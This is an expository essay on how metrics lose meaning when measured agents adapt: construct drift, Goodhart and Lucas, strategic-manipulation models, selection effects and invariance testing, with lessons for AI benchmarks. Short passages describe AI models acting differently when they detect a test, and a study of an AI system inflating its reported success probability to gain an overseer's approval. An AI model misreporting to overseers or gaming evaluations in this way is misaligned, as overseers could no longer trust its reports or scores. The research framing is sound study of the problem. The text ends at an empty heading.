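# How performance metrics lose their meaning when the agents they measure adapt, with lessons for AI benchmarks

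## What a score measures and how that can change

A performance metric is a number used in place of something harder to observe, such as an exam mark for a student's grasp of mathematics or a benchmark score for an AI model's programming skill. The people and organisations whose work affects these numbers change their behaviour, sometimes because the number matters to them and sometimes for unrelated reasons. The number can then come to reflect something else without becoming any noisier. Researchers in educational testing, economics and psychology have studied parts of this problem under different names.

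Paz (2026), in *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems*, describes a case from university teaching. As digital platforms and constant connectivity spread, the share of students passing core courses fell, and the share who stayed enrolled but failed without submitting any work for assessment rose. Paz suggests that flexible study made it easy to postpone work, so some students kept their place to preserve their access to the university or their eligibility for financial support, and put their effort elsewhere for the time being. None of this involved cheating, but a dean who saw only the pass rate might conclude that students had become weaker.

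In a hypothetical class, 90% of students submit work and 80% of those pass, so the pass rate among all students is 72%. If submissions drop to 70% and 80% of submitters still pass, the rate falls to 56%, even though the students who submit do as well as before.

Paz's evidence is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. The same pattern appeared in Mathematics and in Physics, which makes bad teaching in one subject a less likely cause. The decline also levelled off, whereas Paz would expect a continuing loss of ability to produce a continuing fall. But a one-off drop in how well schools prepare their leavers would also affect both subjects and then level off. Paz gives no figures and makes no causal claim, so a real decline remains possible. The case does show that a falling pass rate alone is not enough to determine whether ability has declined.

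### Constructs, indicators and reliability

A construct is the attribute that a test's makers want its score to reflect, such as mathematical ability. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people infer it from an indicator, which is a quantity they can observe, such as the answer to one algebra question or the mark for a whole exam. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) treats a test taker's observed score as a proxy for unobserved knowledge or skills.

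A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from several indicators together. Given each student's right and wrong answers to forty algebra questions, for example, the model estimates one number per student that best accounts for the pattern. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, writes the basic model as

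y = Λη + ε

where η is the latent variable, y the set of indicators and ε the error particular to each indicator. Λ holds the loadings, which are how strongly each indicator responds to η. A question with a loading near zero is one that strong and weak students answer equally well. Kruasom warns against reading too much into a model that fits. Forty answers may rise and fall together, but that does not make their common source mathematical ability; reading speed could produce a similar pattern.

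Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is consistent rather than random error. If a class sits two equivalent exams a week apart and the students come out in nearly the same order, the exam is reliable. Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular interpretation. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring bias in language technology, gives the example of an IQ test, which is valid to the extent that differences in IQ scores correspond to differences in intelligence. Because validity depends on the interpretation, the same exam can be good evidence that a student knows this term's algebra but poor evidence that the student will become a good engineer.

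A reliability figure does not show which construct a score measures, because of how classical test theory defines a true score. As Lee and Harris explain, a person's true score is the average they would obtain over many repetitions of the measurement, and error is the departure from that average. Anything that affects a person's result in the same way each time becomes part of the true score, so the true score is not the real amount of the construct. Lee and Harris give the example of verbal skill in a test of mathematical computation, which threatens validity but rarely plays any role in estimates of reliability. They add that systematic bias in estimates of proficiency can lower validity, and that if its variance enters the reliability coefficient at all, it raises the coefficient.

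A small calculation shows how far the two can part. Let a score be the sum of the construct C, some other stable influence S and random error E, all uncorrelated. Then

reliability = (Var C + Var S) / (Var C + Var S + Var E)

Suppose Var C is 80, Var S is 0 and Var E is 20, so reliability is 0.80. Some students then take coaching in the exam's question format and others do not, which raises Var S to 80. The construct's share of the variance drops from 80% to 44%, but reliability rises to 160/180, or about 0.89, so an examiner who monitored only reliability would report that the exam had improved.

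### Construct drift and four things that resemble it

Construct drift is a change over time in what a score measures, rather than in how much of the construct is present. Paz interprets the pass rate as having drifted from depending mainly on how well students did the work to depending much more on whether they handed any in.

A score can also change because the construct it measures has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), in discussing reliability, points out that most people get shorter as they age, so a lower height reading in old age reflects a real change in the person, not a fault in the tape measure. Similarly, algebra marks can rise because better teaching has improved students' algebra. This is the hardest of the confusions to clear up because the marks alone look the same whether or not students' algebra has improved.

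Random error is easier to recognise than drift. *Measurement and Fairness* also describes Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with over 26 years' experience. A value-added model, which estimates a teacher's contribution to pupils' test results, gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Such errors are large for one person but mostly cancel out in the average of a large group. Drift remains in the average because the same influence can push thousands of scores in one direction.

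Scores can also bunch near the maximum. A spelling test of twenty common words separates seven-year-olds well but hardly separates adults. Most adults will score 19 or 20, so their scores will correlate weakly with any other spelling test and will be less reliable, because little consistent variation remains. Even so, the test still measures spelling, and harder words would restore the spread. But if coaching has changed what a score reflects, harder questions of the same type may only separate people by how much coaching they had.

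Some tests never measured what their makers hoped. A mathematics exam in dense English, given to pupils who have just begun to learn the language, measures reading from the start. Evidence of drift must show that the score once supported the interpretation and now supports it less well. *When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026), a conceptual paper on English-language admissions tests, also distinguishes drift from an original design flaw.

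These conditions can occur together. In the same year, a class may learn more algebra, pick up tricks for the exam and cluster near the top marks, which raises the question of how much each contributed to the rise in scores.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Researchers who evaluate training in organisations had a related difficulty with questionnaires. When employees rate their managers before and after the managers take a course, higher ratings the second time don't necessarily mean the managers have improved. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) therefore separated three kinds of change, which *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines as follows.

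Alpha change is a real change in the managers' behaviour, while the employees understand the question and use the scale as before. Beta change is recalibration. An employee who rated a behaviour 2 before the course rates the same behaviour 3 afterwards, because the employee's internal standard has moved. Gamma change is redefinition of the construct. After a programme about leadership, "peer leadership" may mean something quite different to the people rating it. Comparing their answers from before and after is then virtually meaningless, unless the programme was meant to change that understanding.

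In the equation above, alpha change is a change in η, beta change is a change in the numbers that connect η to the answers, and gamma change is a change in what η stands for.

Bedeian and colleagues also proposed a way to detect recalibration. Respondents rate every item twice at each date, once for how things are and once for how they would like them to be. By the researchers' definition, the ideal cannot undergo alpha change, so it can serve as a fixed point. They regress each respondent's later ideal ratings on the earlier ones. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 indicate no recalibration. An intercept of 1 and a slope of 1 mean that every rating has shifted up one point, so an old 2 is now a 3. If an employee with this shift rated actual conditions as 2 before the course and 3 after it, converting the old rating to the new scale gives 1 + (1 × 2) = 3, so the two ratings show no improvement.

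The method assumes that people apply one internal scale to both kinds of rating at a single sitting. It is weaker at detecting gamma change. If the earlier and later ideals barely correlate, respondents may have redefined the construct, but the cause may also be a badly administered or scored questionnaire, and the method offers no way to distinguish these explanations.

Health researchers call the same family of effects response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* cites patients with life-threatening diseases who report a stable or improving quality of life, which suggests that patients' new experiences change what the questions mean to them.

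Recalibration can also happen in a testing programme's own scale, without any change of mind in the test taker. In *A Scale Drift Study*, Liu, Curley and Low (2009) had test takers in 2005 sit 1994 and 2001 forms of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The researchers then linked the old form to the newer one afresh and compared the resulting score conversion with the original. The verbal scale had drifted upward and the mathematics scale downward, by similar amounts. Anyone comparing average scores from those years would have mistaken part of this drift for a change in the students.

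Paz's students fit the scheme imperfectly. The behavior that feeds into the pass rate changed, but nobody redefined mathematical ability, and Paz does not report that markers became stricter. Gamma change comes closest, since the earlier and later figures are no longer comparable, but here people changed what they do rather than how they understand a question.

### How researchers use the term

"Construct drift" has no settled meaning in the measurement literature. Paz defines it as a gradual or abrupt change in the meaning of a construct over time and credits the idea to Haertel (2006), the chapter on reliability in the fourth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. That credit is unconfirmed, and a chapter on reliability would be an unlikely place to find the idea. Lee and Harris, who wrote the corresponding chapter for the fifth edition, cite Haertel on the idea of repeating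 a measurement and on generalizability theory, which splits measurement error by its sources. Neither topic is about a change of construct, so it is safer to treat the definition as Paz's own.

Gui uses the phrase differently, to mean a change in the world that the score refers to, which can happen even if the test and test takers' conduct in the exam room stay the same. For example, university students now read, draft and revise with AI tools, while English tests still require unaided work. Gui explicitly distinguishes this from drift in the psychometric sense. Gui presents no data but identifies a problem common to both kinds of drift: reliability, agreement between raters and correlations with similar tests can all stay high while the drift occurs.

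Researchers can also change what a score measures. Kruasom notes that when indicators make up a construct rather than reflect it, leaving one out can redefine the construct. For example, dropping income from an index of socioeconomic status changes what the index measures, even if its name stays the same.

Older terms cover neighbouring ground:

- Item parameter drift is a change over time in how a single question behaves, for example in its difficulty for people at the same level of the construct. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift* (2021), on a widely reused school test, lists among its causes disclosure of questions by earlier students and change in the test construct.
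- Trait drift is a change in the latent variable beneath a scale. *Rasch Scale Stability in the Presence of Item Parameter and Trait Drift* treats it as separate from changes in the items and warns that either can lead to inaccurate comparisons and misclassified examinees.
- Measurement invariance is the condition that people at the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group or the date. When it fails over time, as *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* explains, an apparent change may reflect a shift in the meaning or functioning of the items.

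Item parameter drift can be a symptom of construct drift, but it doesn't prove that the construct has drifted. If one question on a forty-question algebra test leaks, that question becomes easier, but the other thirty-nine still measure algebra.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

People who discuss corrupted metrics usually cite one of three older claims, each narrower than most people think. Two come from economics and one from the study of social programmes.

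Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) restates it, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Central banks had been using measures of the money supply to guide policy, relying on past statistical links between money and the wider economy. In Goodhart's own account, reproduced in a blog post titled *goodharts law* (2018), the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 might have weakened such links anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme where the authorities had chosen a target. Goodhart intended the line as a joke, but there was some evidence for it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, reports a comparison by Andersen of several developed economies, in each of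 which the targeted money measure behaved differently from the other money measures.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase, though Paz attributes it to Goodhart's 1975 paper. The original concerns a relationship between two quantities and does not mention constructs.

According to Paz's summary, Campbell argued in 1979 that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. Goodhart's sentence does not cover this damage to the underlying activity. Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot assume that a relationship estimated under one policy will hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. Similarly, at Paz's university, a link between enrolment and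 effort observed before digital platforms spread may not hold afterwards. Lucas's argument fits this case better than Goodhart's because the trouble began with new technology, not with new pressure on the pass rate.

None of the three claims identifies what a score measures once people have adapted to it. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, include coaching, reallocation of teaching, triage and cheating among the unintended consequences of pressure on schools to raise test results. Any of these can raise scores and weaken their link with wider learning, as all three claims predict, but the higher scores mean different things. After coaching, they may reflect familiarity with the question format. If teachers have moved lessons towards the tested topics, pupils may have learned those topics but not the rest. Triage, in which teachers concentrate on pupils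 close to the pass mark, can produce real learning for a few. Scores from altered answer sheets carry no information about the pupils' learning. Ho and Polikoff therefore reject validating a test under low stakes and then applying the result to its use for accountability; the evidence has to come from the conditions in which people will use the score.

In an early example from AI research, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and select the sentences supporting their answers. The leaderboard scored those explanations by their overlap with sentences that human annotators had marked. The researchers collected human ratings of ten of the systems and found that the automatic scores correlated poorly with them, and that the scores became less informative the more often developers used them.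 They cite Goodhart's law, which describes this loss of information well enough but offers no method for finding out what a higher overlap score had come to reflect.

AI benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. They raise the same question because developers can choose training data and methods with those tasks in mind. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so a score may partly reflect that behavior.

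## Formal models of agents who adapt to a measure

Economic theorists have since modelled what a score measures after people respond to it, a question Goodhart and Lucas left open. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik studied people who want to look good to whoever sees their results, and who differ in both their underlying quality and how easily they can make themselves look better. Their *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021) added a decision-maker who chooses how much weight to give the results.

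### Natural action and gaming ability

Suppose a college awards scholarships on the basis of an admissions test. In the 2021 model each student has two traits. The natural action, η, is the score the student would get if nothing depended on it. (In the previous section the same letter stood for any latent variable.) Gaming ability, γ, is how far the student can raise the score in response to incentives, perhaps because of a good tutor or a willingness to cheat. The college wants students with higher η to get larger scholarships, but it sees only the score x. It announces a rule

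y = βx + β₀

where y is the scholarship, β is the weight on the score and β₀ is a constant. The student wants a large y but finds it more and more costly to push the score above its natural level. Frankel and Kartik write the student's payoff as

y − (x − η)² / (2mγ)

where m is how manipulable the score is for everyone. One more point on the test brings the student β and costs (x − η)/(mγ). The student keeps preparing until the two are equal, which gives

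x = η + mβγ

When m is 1 and β is 0.5, a student with η = 60 and γ = 20 scores 70, and so does a student with η = 68 and γ = 4. The college gives them the same scholarship. If the college set β to 0, the students would have no incentive to raise their scores and would score 60 and 68, but the college would then be ignoring the scores.

How much the score reveals about each trait depends on the weight. Suppose the traits are uncorrelated, and let k be m times the standard deviation of γ, divided by the standard deviation of η. Then

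corr(x, η) = 1 / √(1 + k²β²)

corr(x, γ) = kβ / √(1 + k²β²)

At β = 0 the score is a perfect measure of η and carries no information about γ. As kβ grows, the score's correlation with η falls towards 0 and its correlation with γ rises towards 1. The 2019 paper has the same result for people who care what an observer believes about them. When the stakes rise or the score becomes easier to manipulate, it becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural action. Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's results to additional observers can make them less informative for the existing ones. For example, if employers began to ask for a test that colleges already used, students would have more reason to prepare for it, and colleges might learn less from it.

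The harm comes from differences in how people respond. If every student had γ = 10, all scores would rise by the same amount and the college could subtract it. A positive correlation between the traits also limits the damage. Frankel and Kartik expect one in college admissions, because better-off families can help with both schooling and test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible among online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

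### A ten-item test

The model treats the score as a single number, but most tests add up many items, and that makes it possible to calculate reliability. Suppose a test has ten items, each of the form

itemᵢ = η + sγ + eᵢ

where s is the strength of the response to incentives (mβ in the model above) and eᵢ is random error particular to the item. Let η, γ and every eᵢ have a variance of 1 and be independent of one another. Averaging the ten items leaves η and sγ as they were, because every item contains them, but reduces the error variance to 1/10. The variance of the mean score is therefore 1 + s² + 0.1. All of it except the 0.1 is consistent, so

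reliability = (1 + s²) / (1.1 + s²)

The covariance of the mean score with η is just the variance of η, which is 1. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(mean, η) = 1 / √(1.1 + s²)

and by the same steps the correlation with γ is s / √(1.1 + s²).

| s | Reliability | Correlation with η | Correlation with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1.1 = 0.91 | 1/√1.1 = 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/2.1 = 0.95 | 1/√2.1 = 0.69 | 0.69 |
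| 2 | 5/5.1 = 0.98 | 1/√5.1 = 0.44 | 0.89 |

At s = 2 the test is more reliable than at s = 0 or s = 1, but it mostly measures gaming ability. The correlation between any two items is (1 + s²)/(2 + s²), which rises from 0.50 at s = 0 to 0.67 at s = 1 and 0.83 at s = 2. Every item contains the same sum, η + sγ, so a model with one latent variable fits the items as well at s = 2 as at s = 0.

The example is designed to make drift hard to detect by having incentives affect all ten items equally. On a real test, coaching probably helps more with some items than with others.

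### Why a decision-maker should underweight the score

A college that has only seen scores from a time when nothing depended on them will find that x equals η and set β to 1, which Frankel and Kartik call the naive policy. Once students respond, the old estimate is wrong. The college can re-estimate from new data, but students will respond to the new weight too. Repeating this may lead to a fixed point, where the resulting data justify the weight the college uses. In the paper's illustration, the fixed point is 0.7, but the best weight is lower, at about 0.6. At that weight, a regression of η on the scores would give a coefficient of about 0.75, so the college would appear to be giving the scores too little weight.

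In the paper's example, m and both variances are 1, and the two traits are uncorrelated and average zero. When students respond to a weight of β, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²). A college that starts with a weight of 1 therefore gets a new estimate of 0.5. Students then prepare less, so the next estimate is 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73, and the sequence settles at about 0.68. At that weight the college makes the best possible use of the scores it receives, but it treats the students' behaviour as fixed even though its own rule caused it.

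To see what the college gains by going lower, write out the error in the scholarship. Since y = βx and x = η + βγ,

y − η = −(1 − β)η + β²γ

and the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. At the naive weight of 1 this equals 1, which is no better than ignoring the test altogether. At the fixed point it is 0.318. The lowest value, 0.289, comes at a weight of about 0.59, where the data would appear to justify 0.74.

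Frankel and Kartik split the error into two parts. Information loss is the error that remains even if the college makes the best linear use of the scores. Misallocation is the extra error from using them in some other way. At the fixed point there is no misallocation, so the whole error of 0.318 is information loss. A small cut in the weight from there adds very little misallocation, because misallocation is at its minimum, but it reduces gaming straight away. At a weight of 0.59, information loss falls to 0.258 and misallocation rises to only 0.031.

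The improvement over the fixed point is about 9% in this example, but it can be far larger. If natural action and gaming ability are almost perfectly negatively correlated, then for some values of the other parameters the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the score, while the best weight gives nearly perfect allocations.

### What the advice depends on

The college has to be able to commit to using 0.59. Once the scores are in and the students can no longer change them, it would make better decisions about that year's applicants by using 0.74 instead. If students expect it to switch, they will prepare accordingly, and the college will end up back at the fixed point.

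Competition makes it harder to give a measure less weight than the data justify. A bank that does this with credit scores will lose out to banks that don't, and a college competing for the best applicants faces the same problem. Frankel and Kartik suggest that admissions may be less accurate when the college sector is more competitive. A government rule or collusion between the colleges could in principle keep the weight down.

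Giving a score less weight is different from discarding it. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) find that, under a broad set of assumptions, a college never does worse by requiring test scores than by making them optional, because it can decide how much to use them. They report that this holds even when some students can prepare more easily than others, as long as the college can commit to how it will use the scores.

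The advice also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about η. Suppose the college also values whatever makes students good at preparing for tests, and wants scholarships to match (1 − κ)η + κγ. With m = 1 and uncorrelated traits, the advice reverses once κ passes about 0.38, and the college should give the score more weight than at the fixed point. The advice can also reverse if the college values additional student effort for its own sake.

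*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) examines how higher stakes affected scores on Brazil's national exam, the ENEM. From 2009, the country's federal universities, which include most of its elite institutions, began to replace their own entrance tests with the ENEM at different times. Many final-year pupils took the exam anyway, because the government used it to report on schools, so similar pupils sat the same exam with much more at stake in some states and years than in others. Full adoption by a state's federal universities widened the gap between private and public school pupils by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations, about 9% of the earlier gap. Private school pupils' scores rose and public school pupils' scores barely changed, as would happen if private school pupils were better able to game the exam.

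Yet the scores became better predictors of success at university. Their correlations with staying enrolled and graduating rose by roughly 10–30%. Prediction also improved among students on the same degree programmes, so high scorers getting into better programmes doesn't fully explain the change. Private school pupils improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most on those that best predicted university outcomes. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the data came too early in people's careers.

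The study compares the ENEM when schools had less reason to prepare students for it with the same exam once they had more. Reyes and colleagues think that preparatory schools mostly switched from the old entrance tests to the ENEM, so the study doesn't compare coaching with no coaching. Even so, it gives strong reason not to treat everything that raises a score under pressure as noise, because "gaming ability" here seems to have included a capacity for learning and hard work that universities would want to know about.

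### When adaptation does little harm

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, better candidates can also send a good signal more easily. Everyone may waste effort on looking good, but the better candidates go further, so an observer can still rank them correctly. Frankel and Kartik's equation shows why. If gaming ability γ always equals natural action η, then x = (1 + mβ)η, and dividing by 1 + mβ recovers η exactly. If γ can vary separately from η, the score depends on two traits, and a score of 70 could belong to either of the two students described earlier.

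*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) has a related result for the oversight of AI systems. An overseer asks a system how likely a proposed action is to succeed, rewards it for accuracy, and approves the action if the reported probability is high enough, which gives the system a reason to inflate its report. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.6 chance of success, the penalty for a false report is the squared distance from the system's real belief, and approval is worth 0.04 to the system. The overseer should set the bar at 0.8, because (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. A system that believes the chance is 0.7 will report 0.8, losing 0.01 to gain 0.04. A system that believes it is 0.5 would lose 0.09 by reporting 0.8, so it reports truthfully and the overseer rejects the action. The effective cutoff is therefore a real belief of 0.6, as the overseer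 wanted.

The reports are no longer accurate, since a system with any belief between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8, but every approval decision is correct. This works because every system faces the same penalty for inflating its report and the overseer knows that penalty, much as if all students had the same γ.

Effort to raise a score can also improve the construct itself. Frankel and Kartik assume that such effort is pure gaming, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow several kinds of effort, some of which the evaluator wants to encourage. They quote the testing researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation, including working harder, coaching and cheating, and notes that supporters of high-stakes testing want only three of them.

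In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the whole grade depends on the test, the student cheats. If the test and homework have equal weight and marks rise in proportion to the units, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. The student also studies at any other weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

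Whether good weights exist depends on how long the student would need to match the effect of an hour of studying by other means. Here it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so good weights exist. If studying added only 1 unit to each mark, the replacement would take 40 minutes in all, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. They also prove that if any such scheme can produce a particular pattern of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

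Their model assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each mark and that the student responds perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this by assuming that people may misunderstand the rule used to judge them or the causes of their results.

Gaming and real improvement can produce identical scores. In the earlier ten-item test with s = 1, the mean score had a correlation of 0.69 with η. If γ is instead real learning, the student's knowledge on the day of the exam is η + γ, and the same answers give a mean score whose correlation with that knowledge is √(2/2.1), or 0.98.

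Models of competition between AI developers also differ on this point. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) describe developers who divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding to beat their rivals' AI models. They assume that investment always produces real capability, so they ask instead whether a shared leaderboard makes AI models alike, and find that it does not necessarily do so. In one example, two developers are each four times as productive as the other in one field, and each invests only in its own strength. In data from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two AI models' answers, developers improved more in the categories where they lagged but kept some of their own strengths.

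*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyzes the opposite case, in which a developer deliberately trains on a benchmark's datasets. It treats each task as a voter who ranks the AI models, and training on that task's data as a way to manipulate the vote. A real developer can do both, and either could lead to a higher place on the leaderboard.

### Selection and the tail of the gap

A measure can also fail without anyone changing their behaviour, if someone picks the highest scorers from a large enough pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

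M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the real goal and ξ is the gap between them. In most of their results the gap is independent of the goal. They ask what happens to the correlation between M and G among the top scorers as the selection becomes stricter, and find that it depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large gaps occur.

If the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, the correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the gap is exponentially distributed and the goal has an upper limit, the correlation eventually reaches exactly zero. Stricter selection then neither helps nor does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

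In the strong form, selecting harder makes the result worse. This can happen when the gap ξ between the measure and the goal G follows a power law, under which very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1 and the density of the gap falls off as ξ to the power −3.5. Among candidates with a measure of at least 4, those with G = 0 have an average measure of about 6.7, and those with G = 1 have an average of 6. Candidates with a lower G need a larger gap to reach 4, and under a power law, the larger the gap they need, the further they tend to exceed it. As selection becomes stricter still, the average G of those selected falls back to the average for all candidates.

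These differences are very large. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99. By the paper's rough rule for normal distributions, selecting even the top one in fifty billion would be safe. With a heavy-tailed gap, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. But that figure depends on how the goal is distributed. In their example where the goal also follows a power law, harm begins only at around the top one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top.

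El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a 0.8 correlation with users' real satisfaction. The version that did best on the measure had a real satisfaction score of 986, while the best available score was 56,539. They don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems.

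This is a theory of selection, so it applies even to candidates who have never heard of the measure. But adaptation can create the gap. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the gap between the score and natural action is mβγ, so it will have a heavy tail if a few people are far better at gaming than the rest. It also won't be independent of the goal if gaming ability is related to natural action. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with dependence, the average G of the selected group can fall without limit if the largest gaps occur where G is lowest.

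### What an observer should see

An observer sees only the scores from before and after the stakes rose, not η or γ. Gaming should raise the average score by mβ times the average gaming ability, but real learning would raise it too. Reliability should stay high or rise in both cases. Gaming should usually widen the spread of scores (in the ten-item example, the variance of the mean score goes from 1.1 to 2.1 and then 5.1), although it can narrow the spread if people with low η are the best at gaming. Real learning can widen the spread just as much.

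A second measure of the same construct is more useful, provided people had little reason to target it. Suppose the students in the ten-item example also take another ten-item test of the same quality, where nothing is at stake and gaming doesn't help. If the extra points on the first test come from gaming, the correlation between the two tests is 0.91 at s = 0, 0.66 at s = 1 and 0.42 at s = 2, and the average on the second test doesn't change. If the extra points come from real learning, the second average also rises, and the correlation increases slightly, to 0.95 at s = 1. Most cases will fall between these two, with real but smaller gains on the second measure.

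The gains should also be uneven, with people who have more coaching, money or time to prepare gaining most, but the Brazilian results show that this can happen while a score becomes more informative. If the gap has a heavy tail, the very highest scorers should do especially badly on the second measure compared with their first score. Some drop is normal because random error alone will put a few lucky people at the top, so an observer needs to know how much of the drop the test's unreliability would explain.

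Finally, the models predict what happens when only the stakes change. In x = η + mβγ, cutting β brings the score back towards η, whereas knowledge that students have really gained should mostly remain. The prediction is less clear for people who have already learned the tricks of a test, since they may keep using them after the reward has gone.

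## How measurement invariance is tested

An observer without a second measure can still look inside the test. A total score hides how people did on each item and how closely the items go together, and either can change from one year to the next. Tests of measurement invariance use these patterns. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, take the formal definition from Mellenbergh (1989):

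f(x | η, v) = f(x | η), for all x, η and v

Here x stands for a person's item scores, η for the latent variable, v for the person's group or the date of the test, and f for the distribution of scores. The definition applies only to comparisons between students with equal η, so if the 2020 and 2025 classes take the same algebra test, one class may still be better at algebra than the other.

To connect η to the answers, analysts usually take the factor model from earlier and add intercepts:

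x = τ + Λη + ε

The intercepts, τ, are the expected item scores when η is zero, and Λ again holds the loadings. If an item's intercept rises by half a point, everyone gains half a point on it. The effect of a change in the loading depends on the student's ability, η. If the loading rises from 1 to 1.5, a student at η = 2 gains a point, one at η = 0 gains nothing and one at η = −2 loses a point.

### The four levels

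Analysts fit a series of models to both dates at once, and each model adds one restriction to the model before it.

| Level | What must be equal at both dates | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items respond to which latent variable | Use of the same items as indicators of the same latent variable |
| Metric | The above and the loadings | Spread of the latent variable and its correlations with other variables |
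| Scalar | The above and the intercepts | Average level of the latent variable |
| Strict | The above and the error variances | Observed scores, including their spread |

These are the comparisons each level is usually said to allow, and *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, a study of a wellbeing questionnaire, gives much the same list for the first three levels. These rules apply to items with a continuous range of scores. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance isn't enough to compare latent averages when answers are either right or wrong.

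The models are nested, meaning each is a special case of the one before it. A more restricted model can never fit better, so the analyst measures how much worse it fits. A ten-item test at two dates gives 20 item averages and 110 variances and covariances, or 130 observed quantities in total. The configural model estimates 60 parameters, which leaves 70 degrees of freedom. Requiring equal loadings raises this to 79, adding equal intercepts raises it to 88, and adding equal error variances raises it to 98. If a restriction is true, the chi-square statistic, a measure of misfit, should rise by about as much as the degrees of freedom do.

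The scalar step compares the change in each item's average with the item's loading. If average ability rises by 0.5, an item with a loading of 1 should rise by 0.5 points and an item with a loading of 2 should rise by a full point. An item that rises by much more or less than its loading predicts must have changed in some other way.

Many researchers used to skip the intercept test. Wicherts (2007) looked at 110 invariance studies from psychology journals and found that only 27 had tested the intercepts. Of the 69 that reported invariance in their abstracts, only 16 could rule out intercept differences.

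Another problem is that a latent variable has no natural unit. Analysts often supply one by setting the loading of a chosen item to 1 at both dates, which assumes that this item has not changed. Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, argue that tests of equal loadings therefore show only that the loadings at the two dates are proportional. If every loading had doubled, the analyst would find equal loadings and a latent variable with twice the standard deviation.

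### How much misfit is too much

The chi-square test depends heavily on sample size. Suppose that, without gaming, one item in the previous section's ten-item test becomes easier by 0.05 points, or about 4% of its standard deviation. With 1,000 students at each date, requiring the intercepts to be equal would raise chi-square by about 10 on average. The 5% cut-off for nine restrictions is 16.9, so the analyst would usually accept scalar invariance. With 100,000 students at each date, the average rise would be about 120, and the analyst would reject scalar invariance even though the item changed by the same trivial amount.

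Most researchers therefore also look at indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far a model improves on a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) proposed rejecting a restriction if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025), a review of the arguments about invariance, reports that Chen (2007) used the same limit and added a limit of 0.015 on the rise in RMSEA.

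These limits can miss changes that matter. If five of the ten items each become easier by a quarter of a point, the average score rises by an eighth of a standard deviation of ability, even though nobody's ability has changed. The CFI falls by about 0.009, so the scalar model passes on that index. The RMSEA rises from 0 to about 0.03, which exceeds its limit, but real tests seldom start from a perfect fit. If the configural model starts with an RMSEA of 0.05, which many analysts regard as good, the same shift adds less than 0.01 and the scalar model passes on both indices.

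An analyst can therefore check how much a violation matters by estimating the rise in ability with and without the suspect items and seeing whether the difference would change the decision.

### Partial invariance

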